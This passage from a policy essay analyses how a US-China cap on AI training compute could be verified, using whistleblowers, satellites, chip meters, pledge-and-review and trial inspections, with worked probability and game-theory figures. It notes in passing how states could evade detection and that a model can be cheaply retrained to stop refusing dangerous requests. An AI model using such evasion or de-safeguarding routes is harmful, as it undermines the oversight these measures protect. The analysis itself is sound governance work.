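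Insiders are a better source of information than either method. Anyone who pours the concrete, connects the chips or runs the training can report the site. Whistleblowing needs no new technology, and it can reveal what a site is for, which a satellite can't. A state can evade it by keeping the staff small, telling each person very little and punishing anyone who talks. An American engineer who reported a secret site to Chinese inspectors might go to prison for espionage, and a Chinese engineer would probably fare worse. A treaty would have to make such reports legal in both countries and offer informants somewhere safe to live.

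Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), accept that no single verification method will be good enough and propose six largely independent ones. One uses security features inside the chips, two use separate devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. They add that many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced a serious attempt to defeat them.

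The benefit of combining methods depends on their failing for different reasons. Say that satellites have a 50 percent chance of finding a hidden site, and that power records and informants have 30 percent each (all invented). If the three are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.76.

But a tunnel with its own power station evades both satellites and power records, leaving only the 30 percent from informants. A treaty's designers should therefore worry less about how many detection methods they have than about whether one hiding place can evade several of them.

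### What the cap would miss

A cap would weaken as training methods improved, even if everyone obeyed it. Lamberth and Scharre cite a rate for image recognition at which the computing power needed to train a model halves every nine months. At that rate, a model that takes 32,000 chips today would take fewer than 10,000 in about 15 months, and satellites would begin to have trouble detecting the training. It would take about 200 chips by the time meters were common on chips, which is five and a half years away at the earliest. Language models may not follow the same trend, but the pace would have to be far slower for the meters to arrive in time.

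The two governments could lower the cap every year to keep up. Koopmanschap and Barten think that tracking new chips and monitoring declared ones would still work, since inspectors check each chip individually. Searches for hidden sites would stop working once a forbidden run no longer needed a big building, which is a reason to complete the inventory before then.

A cheater could also split a training run across many sites. Thirty-two sites with 1,000 chips each would draw about 1 MW apiece, and none would stand out in satellite images. Training over long distances is slower and more complicated, but the methods are improving. But 32 sites also need 32 landlords and many more staff, so a higher risk of someone informing may offset the lower risk of detection by satellite.

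Even a developer that obeys the limit can reasonably refuse to show its weights, data or code to a rival power, but the proof of training requires at least some of these. Inspectors might use a sealed computer that repeats the calculation and reports only whether the result matches. Both governments would have to trust that computer, including its chips, which probably came from one of the two countries or its allies.

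Most importantly, compute measures size and doesn't show whether a model deceives its users or would help someone make a weapon. A developer can retrain an existing model to stop refusing dangerous requests with a tiny fraction of the compute used to make it, far below any cap. A verified cap might slow the arrival of more capable models without making the permitted ones any safer. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic and OpenAI look for such problems, but Beijing would be very unlikely to accept an assessor chosen by an American company. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) could be a start, because both sides would first have to agree on what a good test is.

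### Pledges with review instead of a cap

The two countries could begin with a looser agreement, modeled on the Paris climate agreement of 2015. Under the Paris agreement, each country sets its own target for cutting emissions, must submit a new plan every five years and reports on its progress at least every two. Experts review the reports. A country that misses its target faces no penalty, though the compliance committee can offer help. Diplomats call this approach pledge-and-review, and it got nearly every country to join.

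The Paris Agreement's record is mixed. About 95 percent of members missed the February 2025 deadline for new climate plans, though many submitted one later. The United States has left twice. Most experts think the world is heading for less warming than was expected in 2015, but still much more than the agreement's goal. Some of the improvement comes from cheap solar panels and batteries, which countries would have bought anyway.

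An AI version could start almost immediately. Each government would publish its own rules for testing and securing frontier models, report twice a year on how its companies had followed them, and answer the other's questions. The United States already has some material for its reports. In December, the companies that signed the White House accord agreed to publish plans for their technical controls by the end of the month and to set minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, according to Folha de Pernambuco. China could report on the rules it already imposes on its own companies. Each government would at least learn from the reports what the other considers dangerous.

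Self-reporting of the kind used in climate agreements would be a poor way to enforce a cap on AI training. Outsiders can estimate a country's carbon emissions from its fuel use and from satellites, so a country that files a false report risks being caught. Nobody can yet do the same for training runs. A country that emits too much one year can also cut more the next, but it can't take back a dangerous model that has escaped or been copied.

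Slow reviews make this worse. In the repeated game between two rivals, promises hold only if δ^k ≥ 0.5, where k is the number of rounds before a breach is noticed. With a report every two years, k can reach eight quarterly rounds, so δ must be at least 0.92. A government that saw even a one-in-ten chance each quarter of one side winning the race outright would cheat, because its δ would be no higher than 0.9.

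### Whether trust has to come first

The United States and China don't need to trust each other to start verifying a limit on AI training, and if they fully did, they wouldn't need inspectors. Each must at least believe that the first step will do it little harm even if the other side is dishonest. People who doubt that a limit could ever be verified often point to the lack of trust between the two governments. It can be an obstacle, because a government that expects its rival to misuse an inspection won't allow one.

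A good example from the Cold War is the treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The US Senate didn't approve it for 16 years, partly because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately from a distance. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure one explosion. Both sides learned how well the methods worked and what the visitors could see, and two years later they brought the treaty into force with new verification rules. Relations were also improving for other reasons, so the experiment was only part of the cause, but it took place before most of the trust had developed.

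The way that inspections build trust can be put in numbers. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is complying, and that each inspection would catch a cheater 30 percent of the time. After n inspections that find nothing, its confidence should be

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7^n).

Confidence reaches 86 percent after five inspections and 97 percent after ten. Even a government that began at 10 percent would reach about 80 percent after ten. But an inspection can build trust only if it might have caught a cheater. If the rival would cheat only at a site that inspectors can't find, confidence should stay at 50 percent however many visits there are. Repeating the same visit also helps less than the formula suggests, because a site that was well hidden on the first visit is probably still well hidden on later ones.

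The US-China dialogue could arrange a similar experiment for AI. Each country would offer one civilian data center with older chips and run a mixture of jobs on it, some of which would break a low cap invented for the test. The other country's inspectors would try to identify those jobs using only the meters, sensors and records that a treaty might allow. Former American officials told Chow that AI safety talks already give Washington useful insight into China's progress and weaknesses, and Beijing has presumably noticed the same opportunity. Each side would therefore suspect the other's inspectors of spying. Using old chips and models that anybody can download would leave very little to steal.
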